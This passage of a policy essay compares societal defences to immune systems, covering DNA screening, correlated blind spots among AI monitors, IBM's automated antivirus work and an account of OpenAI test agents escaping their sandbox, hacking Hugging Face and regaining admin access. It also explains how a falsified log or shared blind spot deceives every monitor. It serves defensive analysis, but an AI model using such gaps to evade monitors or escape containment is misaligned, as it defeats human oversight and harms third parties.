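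Governments in the United States and abroad have been moving from voluntary towards mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders (Hopkins 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). On 5 November 2026 the US government published a policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days (王 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Congress would have to act to cover everyone else (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*).

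Even a fixed safeguard needs updates. In 2025 researchers found a gap in the screening software, and the companies shipped fixes before the study appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The US standard was also due to change on 13 October 2026, from catching sequences that resemble listed ones to catching sequences with a dangerous function. Officials had not issued the promised guidance when Ram (2026) wrote *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* earlier that month. A detector of dangerous functions would be broad in the sense described above, because it could cover threats that nobody has listed.

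### Detecting fraud

A learned defence is much better suited to fraud. Attacks are common enough to provide plenty of examples, a bank can survive most of them, and a trick may work for a few months and then disappear. A permanent safeguard against each trick would be expensive and soon out of date.

The result depends partly on how the defender defines the threat. Individual tricks come and go, but fraud as a whole is always present, so by the same theory banks should also have permanent safeguards against many tricks, such as PINs. They can then use learning against whatever gets past these safeguards.

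In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) give mathematical support for learning from such attacks. Their defender starts without knowing the system's weaknesses and spends nothing on a weakness until someone has used it. After each attack, the defender gradually moves budget to the routes the attacker used, moving more to those that are cheaper to defend. They measure success by the attacker's return, which is his gain divided by the cost of the attack. Over enough attacks, his return against this defender comes as close as one likes to his return against the best fixed defence designed with knowledge of every weakness from the start.

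This seems to contradict the immune theory, which always reserves something for unseen threats, but it depends on two conditions. A defender can wait for unknown threats to appear if no single attack would be catastrophic and the budget can be moved without penalty. Barth and colleagues give the theft of credit card numbers as an example of a loss that a company would regret but survive. DNA screening meets neither condition, because one attack could be catastrophic and a screening system takes months or years to set up.

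### Attackers who look for the gap

The square-root rule also assumes that a threat's frequency doesn't depend on how well the defender covers it. That isn't quite true even of microbes, which evolve to escape immunity. *The size of the immune repertoire of bacteria* (2019) notes that most models of this kind ignore such evolution. Some later models, such as the one in *Adaptive efficiency of information processing in immune-pathogen co-evolution* (Bellamy, Montague and colleagues, 2024), instead treat the two sides as competing in an arms race. Human attackers can respond much faster than microbes, because they can study a defence and choose its weakest point.

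*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares the best defences against chance and against a deliberate opponent, using a model in which protection grows in proportion to spending. It finds that a defender facing chance events should concentrate spending on the sites where it has the greatest effect, while one facing an opponent should spread spending to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites. Both policies differ from the common practice of dividing resources in proportion to risk.

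In the three-threat example, an attacker who sees the 63–30–7 division will use the rarest method, and the defender will take 14 units to find him. An equal division limits the delay to three units whichever method he chooses. If more than about 8% of attackers chose their method this way, the equal division would outperform the square-root rule overall. Against such attackers, if the threats differed in severity, effort should depend on severity rather than past frequency. The square-root rule therefore suits accidents, careless misuse and criminals who repeat whatever worked last time, but not a determined opponent.

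Defenders can also try to hide how they divide their effort. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists "strategic ambiguity" among its goals for 2030, meaning that a malicious customer shouldn't easily be able to tell which DNA suppliers might let an order through. But secrecy is a weak basis for a defence, and Barth and colleagues assumed that attackers would find out how the effort was divided.

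A defender is safer adding measures that help no matter which method an attacker chooses, as Zaremba's biological plans do. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 cites, considers DNA screening necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and preparing hospitals.

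## When do many monitors beat a single strong one?

A defender who can't predict an attacker's method might deploy many monitors (people, programs or AI models that watch activity and raise alarms) and hope that at least one notices the attack. This can work very well if the monitors' misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely. If each of ten such monitors misses 10% of attacks, the chance that all ten miss a given attack is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

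Now suppose that 5% of attacks fall in a blind spot that all ten monitors share. Each monitor still misses 10% of attacks, made up of that 5% and about one in 19 of the rest. Two monitors together miss 5.3% of attacks and three miss 5.01%. The remaining seven add almost nothing, because the joint miss rate can't go below 5%.

A single monitor that misses only 4% of attacks would therefore beat ten of these monitors, or ten thousand. If any one alarm is enough to trigger a response, many weak monitors beat a strong one only when their shared blind spot is smaller than the fraction of attacks the strong one misses. The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's hope that attackers can't fool a whole network of monitors depends on this condition.

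### What a hundred similar monitors are worth

Some monitors produce a noisy reading, such as a score for how suspicious an agent looks, and the defender averages the scores. Let σ² be the variance of each monitor's error, a measure of how widely its errors scatter. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two monitors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. The error of an average of N readings then has the variance:

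σ² × [r + (1 − r)/N]

The second term shrinks as N grows, but the first doesn't. With independent monitors the variance would be σ²/N, so N correlated monitors are worth this number of independent ones:

N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

At r = 0.3, a hundred monitors are equivalent to 100/30.7, or about 3.3, independent ones. The first ten are equivalent to 2.7, so the other ninety add the equivalent of little more than half an independent one. The total never exceeds 1/r, however many monitors the defender adds.

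| Correlation r | 3 monitors | 10 monitors | 100 monitors | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.07 | 2.6 | 6.1 | 12.6 | 14.3 |
| 0.21 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.30 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

At r = 0.3, one monitor with errors about half as large as the others' would beat any number of them.

This effective number describes averages, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. It is also a poor guide to how often all the monitors miss the same attack. In the blind-spot example, the correlation between two monitors' misses is about 0.47, so ten monitors count as 1.9 independent ones. Together, 1.9 independent monitors would miss about 1.3% of attacks, but the ten miss 5%.

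### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Copies of one model add very little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that, in simulated markets, ten copies of the same model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they answered 67.6% of questions correctly, while one copy alone answered 70.2% correctly.

Using different models helps, but less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

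Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked newer models to pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three count as 1.4 independent judges. This estimate is rough, because each model made only about 30 errors on the 400 pairs. Errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). Buying monitors from several companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

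The correlation between a leading model and a small, openly available one was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, and a majority vote of all eleven was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, where those three models were much less accurate, the mixed group was right more often (71.3% against 68.0%). The differences are small, but they suggest that variety helps most when no strong monitor is available.

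A majority vote can do worse than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models in which the majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. To rely on the best single model instead, a defender would have to know in advance which model that was.

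Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculated how much a majority can gain. They assume that each monitor votes according to a hidden score, and that the scores of any two monitors have correlation ρ. If each monitor is right with probability p, the error rate of an infinitely large majority is:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. Li and Hai measured ρ on four tasks, including finding bugs planted in programs, and got about 0.6 for open models from different families. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the formula gives an error rate of about 14%, so an unlimited number of monitors would remove less than a third of a single monitor's 20% error.

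The same study also compared rules for how many votes a committee should require. Choosing the number based on how harmful each kind of mistake is, and allowing for correlation, reduced losses by about 16% compared with a simple majority. Roughly four fifths of that reduction came from considering the harm. A defender can make this improvement without finding any new monitors.

Two other studies show more directly how large shared blind spots can be. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, they would be expected to all miss less than one item in the whole test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 older models all failed the same 160 of about 12,000 questions, or 1.3%, though the answer key may have been wrong for some of them.

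Correlations between forecasting errors are harder to interpret, because an event that nobody could have foreseen pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, but part of this correlation would exist even between models with nothing in common. The paper suggests shared internet text, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as causes, but doesn't test them.

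None of these experiments measured missed attacks. An attacker who looks for inputs that fool several models at once could find more shared weaknesses than ordinary questions reveal.

### Monitoring AI agents in finance

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) apply similar mathematics to AI agents in finance. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. They worry that many agents will depend on the same foundation model, a general-purpose model that companies build products on, so a single fault could affect all of them at once.

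In this model, monitors take noisy readings of an agent at regular intervals. Averaging the readings leaves an error variance of at least rσ², the same floor as in the formula above. This floor slows detection but doesn't prevent it. Monitors built on the same foundation model would face it, and so would monitors that read the same log. If four monitors already read one log, a fifth adds almost nothing, and an attacker who falsifies the log deceives all five.

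A gap in what the monitors observe is worse. Nagaraj and Lee describe a programming agent whose monitors count destructive operations but don't record what the agent destroys. If the agent switches from deleting scratch files to deleting the main copy at the same rate, no number of these monitors will detect the change, but a single monitor that recorded the target would.

How often monitors check also matters. In the paper's example, a trading agent's growing position would take 20 seconds to reach its limit, and a monitor that checks ten times a second would detect it in about 3.5 seconds. By the same formula, ten independent monitors that checked only every 30 seconds would take about two minutes.

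Their strongest conclusion concerns acts that nobody can reverse, such as sending a payment. If these occur at an average rate Λ, the chance of at least one during a time T is:

1 − e^(−ΛT)

At 1% a year, this risk adds up to about 9.5% over ten years, whether there is one monitor or a thousand. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention can reduce it. Companies can enforce a trading limit before an order goes out or remove an agent's permission to make payments, and regulators can limit how many institutions depend on one foundation model.

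These results rest on several assumptions. A few numbers describe the agent's risk and drift with normally distributed noise. Misbehaviour changes their average but not their variability, and an attacker may shift the average in the direction that monitors detect least well. Irreversible acts are instantaneous, and monitors can't change how often they occur. Nagaraj and Lee chose the numerical values for illustration and haven't fitted them to real agents.

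The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that monitoring can't reduce irreversible harm, which holds only when there is no warning. An agent may behave suspiciously for some time before it sends a fraudulent payment, and a monitor that notices can get the agent's access withdrawn. Nagaraj and Lee accept that monitoring can help when an act takes time to become final, but they count a compulsory delay before settlement as prevention because somebody has to build it in beforehand. The argument for such delays and for hard limits is convincing.

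### How a body searches itself

A body has to find an infection before it spreads, but very few of its T cells match any one microbe. A T cell moves to another lymph node about once a day, according to *Search and Learning in the Immune System* (Textor, 2011).

A T cell may miss an antigen if it leaves a lymph node too soon, but it wastes time if it stays too long in a node that has none. Textor calculated how long T cells should stay in each node to find a local infection fastest, and the result matched the several hours they actually stay.

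A horse's immune system has a far larger body to search than a sparrow's, yet it doesn't seem to take much longer to start controlling an infection. Banerjee and Moses (2010), in *Scale Invariance of Immune System Response Rates and Times*, examined data on West Nile virus in 25 species, from a 20-gram finch to a 390-kilogram horse. The amount of virus in the blood peaked after two to four days, and the timing had no significant relationship to body size. They take the peak as the point at which antibodies begin to control the virus.

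To explain this, they compared three ways of arranging lymph nodes in larger animals:

- **More nodes of the same size.** Each node serves a small region, so detection stays fast. But a horse needs far more antibody than a mouse, and a small node has to recruit B cells from many others, which takes longer in proportion to body mass.
- **The same number of larger nodes.** Each node holds enough B cells, but dendritic cells have to travel further. A journey of four hours in a mouse would take about five days in a horse 25,000 times heavier.
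- **More nodes that are also larger.** Both delays grow, but slowly enough for the whole response to remain fast.

The best compromise follows from adding the two delays. If V is the volume of a node and M is body mass, travel time grows as V^(1/3) and recruitment time as M/V². The total, with constants c and b, is:

T = cV^(1/3) + bM/V²

Setting the derivative to zero shows that V should grow as M^(3/7), and the number of nodes as M^(4/7). A horse should then have about 330 times as many nodes as a mouse. This fits almost exactly with the figures that Banerjee and Moses cite, 8,000 nodes for a horse and 24 for a mouse. Humans fit less well, because they have about 20 times as many nodes as a mouse and the rule predicts nearly 100 times as many. Banerjee and Moses acknowledge that they need data from more species.

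Other evidence complicates the claim that response time doesn't depend on body size. Cable, Enquist and Moses (2007), in *The Allometry of Host-Pathogen Interactions*, linked the time between infection and symptoms or death to the host's metabolism, which is slower in larger animals, so a horse may have more time to respond than a smaller animal. Althaus (2015), in *Of mice, macaques and men*, argues that the T-cell response itself depends on body size. But he compares different viruses in mice, macaques and humans, so the viruses may explain the differences in response. The evidence for the trade-off between the two delays is stronger than the evidence for the exact exponents.

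*Biologically Inspired Design Principles for Scalable, Robust, Adaptive, Decentralized Search* (2010) summarises the lesson as "think locally, but act globally". A hospital's own monitor can learn what is normal there and isolate one machine quickly, but repairing a flaw in software that thousands of hospitals use requires coordination. Data travel quickly, so a society is more likely to be limited by how many cases a centre can investigate. Regional centres make sense if local teams lack the staff to respond and a single national centre would be overwhelmed.

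### When one alarm sets off others

Connections between monitors also let mistakes spread. Suppose each alarm causes η further alarms on average, because monitors treat one another's warnings as evidence. One false alarm then leads to this many in total, counting the first:

1 + η + η² + … = 1/(1 − η)

One false alarm leads to an average of two in total when η = 0.5, and ten when η = 0.9. At η = 1 or above, the average total has no limit. Nagaraj and Lee use the same mathematics for harm that spreads from one AI agent to another, and show that splitting a uniformly connected network into m isolated groups divides η by m. If η is 1.5, splitting the network in two lowers it to 0.75, and one false alarm then leads to an average of four in total.

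Isolated groups of monitors can't warn each other about a real attack. Monitors could instead share the original evidence and each judge it independently, so that ten repetitions of one warning aren't counted as ten separate observations. LISYS used a simpler safeguard, in which a cluster of matches made detectors more sensitive only on the computer where the matches occurred.

### How to make monitors independent

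The most reliable way to make monitors independent is probably to have them observe different things. One monitor could read an agent's messages, another could check the bank's payment records, and customers could report losses. An attacker who writes a message that deceives every language model would still have to get past the monitor that checks payment records. This approach is close to what Reis and La Cava call "strategic diversity", and it doesn't require a new kind of AI model.

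Using monitors with different models and training data should also help, though the measurements above show that coming from different companies is weak evidence that monitors differ in either. Retraining every organisation's monitor on the same list of past attacks can undo this benefit, because the monitors will all improve against those attacks but may also acquire the same blind spots.

Giving monitors separate owners protects against failures that have nothing to do with the models. If one company runs every monitor, a single intrusion or management order can disable them all. When ownership is split, an attacker has to corrupt several owners. Nagaraj and Lee cite a classic result that a group can reliably agree only if fewer than a third of its members are corrupt, or fewer than half if their communication meets stricter conditions. Using the median of the monitors' readings instead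 of the average limits the influence of a few corrupt monitors. But it raises the variance by a factor of π/2, so the defender needs about 57% more independent monitors for the same precision.

The monitors' owners also need different incentives from one another. A company that monitors its own AI agents may lose customers when it reports a problem, and an outside firm that depends on that company for contracts may lose business too. The two could use entirely different models and still stay silent about the same incidents. An insurer that has to pay for the damage has more reason to report problems, although it may also be too quick to restrict harmless agents.

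A defender can test whether monitors fail independently by staging attacks and counting how many get past all of them. Testing each monitor separately would not reveal the blind spots they share. If the monitors together catch all of 300 randomly chosen test attacks, the defender can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of attacks of that kind would get past every monitor.

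## Can a whole society learn from one attack, and fast enough?

A monitor that catches an attack protects the organisation that runs the monitor. Everyone else stays exposed to the same attack until they hear about it and act. In a body, the lymphocytes that match an invader multiply and circulate, so an infection in the foot also prepares the hand. A society has to do this deliberately. Somebody has to notice, report and analyse the attack, then make a remedy, distribute it, install it in thousands of places and keep it current. These jobs usually fall to different organisations.

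If the steps follow one another, their delays add up, so speeding up just one may achieve little. Suppose analysing an attack takes six hours and installing the remedy takes a week. Cutting the analysis to 40 minutes would shorten the whole process by only about 3%.

### IBM's digital immune system

Engineers at IBM tried to automate almost the whole chain in the 1990s. In 1991 David Chess, a researcher there, proposed that computers should detect new viruses themselves, send samples to a central clearing house and receive patterns for recognising them (Bussa, *The Future of Fighting Viruses*). At the time, viruses took months to spread around the world because people carried them between PCs on floppy disks, and customers also went months between updates of their antivirus software. The internet then sped up the spread. Jeffrey Kephart, who led the work, told the Los Angeles Times (1997)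 that viruses could now spread in hours, so defenders would have to respond in minutes.

*An immune system for cyberspace* (Kephart, Sorkin and Swimmer, 1997) presented a system meant to do this. Software on each PC kept a short fingerprint of every program. When a program changed, the software tried to rebuild the original by cutting out a block of inserted code. If that worked, the change was almost always a virus, because cutting out a block doesn't reverse an ordinary software update. IBM knew of no confirmed false alarm from this test in its first three years of use.

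The PC then sent an encrypted copy of the suspect file to the company's administrator, who could check it for confidential material before passing it to IBM. A computer in IBM's laboratory ran the virus in a sealed environment and let it infect decoy programs. The computer compared the decoys before and after infection to determine how to remove the virus. It also chose a signature, a short stretch of code that scanners could use to recognise the virus. The signature had to match every infected sample and none of about 20,000 ordinary programs. This test is much like negative selection, and it was practical because IBM had a large sample of self, in this case ordinary programs.

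The laboratory sent the cure back to the company that had supplied the file, and IBM planned for every other customer to receive it too. The prototype analysed most viruses in under two minutes and needed about five for macro viruses, which hide in documents. IBM estimated that an administrator could then update 1,000 PCs in less than half an hour.

IBM's system was slower in commercial use but still much faster than people. In March 1999, Symantec's staff took six hours to produce a cure for Melissa, a virus that spread by email. The system could do it in 40 minutes, according to MIT Technology Review's *Automated Virus Busters* (2000). If the number of infected computers doubled every hour, one would become 64 in six hours but fewer than two in 40 minutes.

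Handling the volume of samples turned out to be harder than analysing them. During an epidemic, the number of samples arriving at an antivirus company could rise a thousandfold, enough to crash most websites of the period. IBM therefore put gateways in front of the laboratory. A gateway checked each sample against files that the laboratory had already analysed and, if it found a match, returned the known cure. If the laboratory was still working on the same file, the gateway acknowledged the sample and sent the cure later. A society that collected reports of AI incidents would need a similar way to handle duplicates, since a thousand victims of one attack might report it on the same morning.

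IBM had a good system but few antivirus customers. Symantec and McAfee together made almost 60% of antivirus sales in 1997, so IBM's technology reached the market through a competitor, Symantec, which licensed it in May 1999. Symantec planned to release the system in phases, aiming to produce cures within hours and eventually minutes, according to ESJ's *IBM, Symantec Team Automates Anti-Virus Efforts* (1999). The commercial product appeared in October 2000, nine years after Chess's proposal. The business magazine CFO reported that it typically delivered a cure in under an hour, though an analyst doubted that even this was fast enough.

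Bussa also lists some limits. The system couldn't restore files that a virus had destroyed, it might not cope with an entirely new kind of virus, and a single analysis centre would be an attractive target. The laboratory still passed difficult samples to human analysts, and administrators could hold back samples or test a cure before installing it.

IBM's engineers acknowledged that analysing viruses on each PC would have been closer to the body's distributed immune system, but they found a central laboratory faster, more convenient and more secure. The design also depended on viruses copying themselves, which let the laboratory produce as many samples as it needed and test the cure on them. But an AI agent's behaviour depends on its model, its instructions, its tools and whatever it comes across, so an analyst may be unable to reproduce an incident. AgentAntibody partly avoids this problem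 by storing a description of an attack, but so far it has done so for one user at a time.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the dates here come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

OpenAI could have responded much earlier. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that models under test had reached the internet by 26 May and that an internal team noticed. Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI let the evaluation run. The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, 46 days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face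 breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Better detectors alone would not have fixed this, because OpenAI detected the problem in May and did not act on it.

The agents took less than 13 hours to get from a single foothold to high-level access across several groups of Hugging Face's machines. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data.

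On 19 July, OpenAI's security software flagged unusual activity in its research systems, but nothing yet connected it with Hugging Face. A day later, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored and warned the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that this is how OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible.

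Hugging Face's investigators had also found the network name of an OpenAI server. If they already had it on 17 July, comparing findings that day could have saved up to three days. A clearing house that matched such clues automatically, as IBM's gateways matched files, might have made the connection without a lucky phone call. But the attack had ended by then, so the main benefit would have been a quicker clean-up. Acting on the warning in May might have prevented the attack.

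The clean-up was difficult. OpenAI blocked the evaluation on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything that used the family of models involved. On 29 July they found one more version still running. If the owner of a model needs nine days to find every running copy, a society with thousands of model owners will need much longer to install a remedy everywhere.

The agents benefited from the earlier attack before OpenAI did. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found material the first agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems. The same day, other agents exploited a recently published flaw that was still unpatched on the machines they were using. Publishing a flaw lets defenders fix it, but it also helps attackers until the fix is in place.

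Some lessons did reach other organisations. OpenAI told JFrog, whose software it had been using, about the flaws its agents had found, and helped check the patches. It published preliminary findings on 21 July and its technical report on 26 August, 46 days after the agents first got into Hugging Face.

| Step | IBM's system and a computer virus | The attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Software on the PC | OpenAI saw escapes by 26 May; its alarm came on 19 July |
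| Report | Encrypted sample sent to IBM | Public disclosure on 16 July |
| Analyse | 2 to 5 minutes in the prototype | OpenAI's role found on 20 July; full report on 26 August |
| Make a remedy | Signature and repair instructions from the same analysis | New credentials, software patches and a block on the evaluation |
| Distribute | The same cure for every customer | Different remedies for different organisations |
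| Install | About half an hour for 1,000 PCs (estimate) | Last copy of the models found on 29 July |
| Keep current | Regular updates | New monitoring, still being extended |

Society can learn from one attack, but a specific fix spreads much more easily than a general lesson. An antivirus company could send everyone the same file, but after this attack Hugging Face needed new credentials, JFrog's customers needed patches, and OpenAI had to rebuild part of its research network. Other AI developers needed to check whether their own test environments had similar weaknesses, which no software update could do for them.

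### Responding within 30 minutes

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying, and it now has people on call day and night for the most serious alarms. If they can't show within 30 minutes that such an alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to stop an evaluation automatically when nobody answers.

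This reverses the rule in LISYS, which treated an unanswered alarm as false. The new rule suits an attack that can spread in 13 hours, though it makes every false alarm more harmful.

OpenAI claims that the current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been early enough to prevent the breach if somebody had acted. But OpenAI made this judgement after studying the attack, which is like testing a vaccine only against the strain used to make it, and the next attack may look different.

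Outside checks are also limited. OpenAI commissioned an analysis from METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, but asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but not the warnings in May or the response after 19 July. The public therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's account of how it missed its best opportunities to learn.

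### Reports that arrive late or never

The attack on Hugging Face became public fairly quickly because the victim had found it and was willing to say so. In another incident that summer, an AI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, but the government didn't hear about it until 10 September. The government therefore lost 84 days in which it might have looked for the same weakness elsewhere.

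By contrast, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, an open-source maintainer rejected malicious code. Maintainers decide which changes go into a freely shared program, so this one could spot the problem and stop it in a single step. The code never got in, so nobody else had to install a fix. Local detection like this is the fastest kind, but it protects only one project, and other maintainers can learn from it only if somebody tells them what to look for.

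A legal duty to report is meant to close this gap. Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, proposes that large AI developers should report "critical safety incidents" to a government agency within 15 days of discovering them. Four kinds of event would count:

- the theft or malicious alteration of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
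- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

It isn't clear that the attack on Hugging Face would qualify. It didn't involve the theft of OpenAI's weights, and no injuries have been reported. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents had tried to mislead human reviewers, as opposed to the automatic graders. The attack might count under the second heading if the damage was serious enough. The escapes OpenAI noticed in May almost certainly wouldn't count, but a report on them would have been the most useful. With a 15-day limit, it would have been due by 10 June, a month before the attack. Constantin adds that European rules may not cover the internal model that OpenAI blames for most of the attack.

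This is a good argument for requiring reports of near misses as well as harm. That would produce many more reports, and an agency would need something like IBM's gateways to sort them. It would also need to be able to act on them. A report of the May escapes would have helped only if the agency had recognised the danger and pressed OpenAI to stop the evaluation.

A time limit that starts at discovery also doesn't speed up detection. In the Medicare case, it could have shortened only the part of the 84 days after discovery. The 15-day limit is also 720 times as long as the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows itself internally. Fifteen days may be reasonable for a considered account of an incident, but it is too slow for warning other possible victims. Two reports would work better: a short one immediately, with the clues others need to check their own systems, and a full one later.

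Firms have several reasons to keep quiet about an attack. A report may expose customers' data, which is why IBM let administrators inspect files before sending them. It may also reveal a weakness the firm hasn't fixed. Customers may leave or sue, and competitors who stay silent about similar incidents will look safer. A firm may also not know that an incident involves anyone else. On 19 July, OpenAI had an alarm but no reason to think another company was involved.

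Anthropic's proposal deals with some of these. It would exempt incident reports from public-records laws, fine companies that don't report, and protect employees who raise concerns. The exemption makes reporting less risky for the firm, but it also limits who learns from the report. Anthropic wants the reports to go to federal agencies and national laboratories, and says less about warning other companies. It does propose a channel for developers to tell one another and the agency about attempts to copy their models.

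Companies in banking, energy and other industries already share threat reports with their competitors through joint organisations, called information sharing and analysis centres in the United States. A similar organisation for AI incidents would need to include more than AI developers. In the July incident, Hugging Face was the victim, JFrog had to fix its software, and any company with a similar setup was at risk.

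### How long is the adaptation window?

How quickly society must learn from an attack depends on who has the capability behind it. The adaptation window is the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability. During this window, defenders have to worry mainly about a few developers and their customers. Afterward, almost anyone can use the capability, and developers can no longer withdraw it.

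Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models, which people can download and run themselves, trail the best models by about four months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that two leading Chinese models trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Cure for the Melissa virus with IBM's system | 40 minutes |
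| Start of the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's discovery of its role | 9 days |
| Latest date for the first escapes to the start of the attack | 46 days |
| Agent's access to the Medicare portal to the government's learning of it | 84 days |
| Lag of open models | About 120 days |
| Lag of two Chinese models on cyber tasks | About 120 to 210 days |
| Proposal of IBM's digital immune system to commercial product | 9 years |

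A delay like the one in Australia would use up 84 of the 120 days before anyone responsible began to analyse the incident, leaving about five weeks to make, distribute and install a remedy. A response as fast as Hugging Face's would leave much more time.

These lags are only rough guides. A model that matches last winter's best model on a set of test tasks won't necessarily be as useful to a criminal, who also has to learn to use it and pay for the computing. But defenders can also have less time than the lags suggest. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model leaked online one week after the company made it available to researchers on request. Some threats leave defenders no time to prepare. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on a model that OpenAI had never released, so the first harm came before the capability had spread.

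Four months may be enough to patch a program, replace credentials or add a new pattern to a monitor, but not to build most physical defences. Anthropic points out that stockpiles, surveillance systems and hardened infrastructure take years, so nobody can put them in place during a crisis. Zaremba similarly argues that societies took millennia to become resilient to fire and decades for electricity, but will have only years for AI. Learning from attacks can therefore work for software and rules, but other defences have to be in place before the attack.

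### Giving defenders a head start

Developers could give defenders more time by letting them use a strong model before everyone else. A hospital's software supplier could then search its programs for flaws and fix them before attackers had an equally capable tool. If a developer gave trusted defenders access two months before release, and open models caught up four months after release, the defenders would have six months.

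Hugging Face's experience shows why access matters during an attack too. In a statement quoted in The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info*, the company advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident. This would keep stolen credentials and other evidence in-house and avoid what it called "guardrail lockout", a false alarm in which a commercial model's safeguards block a defender's questions because they look like part of an attack, leaving the defender without help. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted "broad access to AI for every defender", as Geo News' *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw* (2026) reported.

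But a model that a company can run on its own machines will usually be open, and so about four months behind the best. Such a model may be good enough against ordinary criminals. A defender facing agents that run on an unreleased model would have the weaker tool unless a developer had arranged early access.

The evidence that early access works is still indirect. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge showed that AI can greatly shorten analysis and repair. Since the attack, OpenAI has used its own models to look for weaknesses in its critical systems. Neither shows that outsiders who receive a strong model early suffer fewer successful attacks.

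Early access also adds risk, because every organisation that receives a powerful model is another place from which somebody could steal or misuse it. Anthropic therefore wants anyone with this access to meet security standards that match the possible damage. Large companies are the easiest partners to vet, but they can already afford good security. Zaremba wants to put significant money into defenders with fewer resources, who will find it much harder to adopt AI tools quickly.

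Such defenders may need staff more than they need a better model. If an AI tool finds 100 flaws a month in a hospital's systems and the hospital can fix 40, the hospital will have 240 known, unfixed flaws after four months. A list of these would be very valuable to an attacker. The model speeds up the steps that were already getting faster, so a developer that offers early access should also help test and install the fixes.

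## Can people be inoculated against manipulation by AI?

People can't be patched the way software can. Psychological inoculation tries to protect them from manipulation by showing them weakened examples of it, so that they resist the real thing later. Researchers have tested it on tens of thousands of people, so there is far more evidence about it than about most proposals for a societal immune system.

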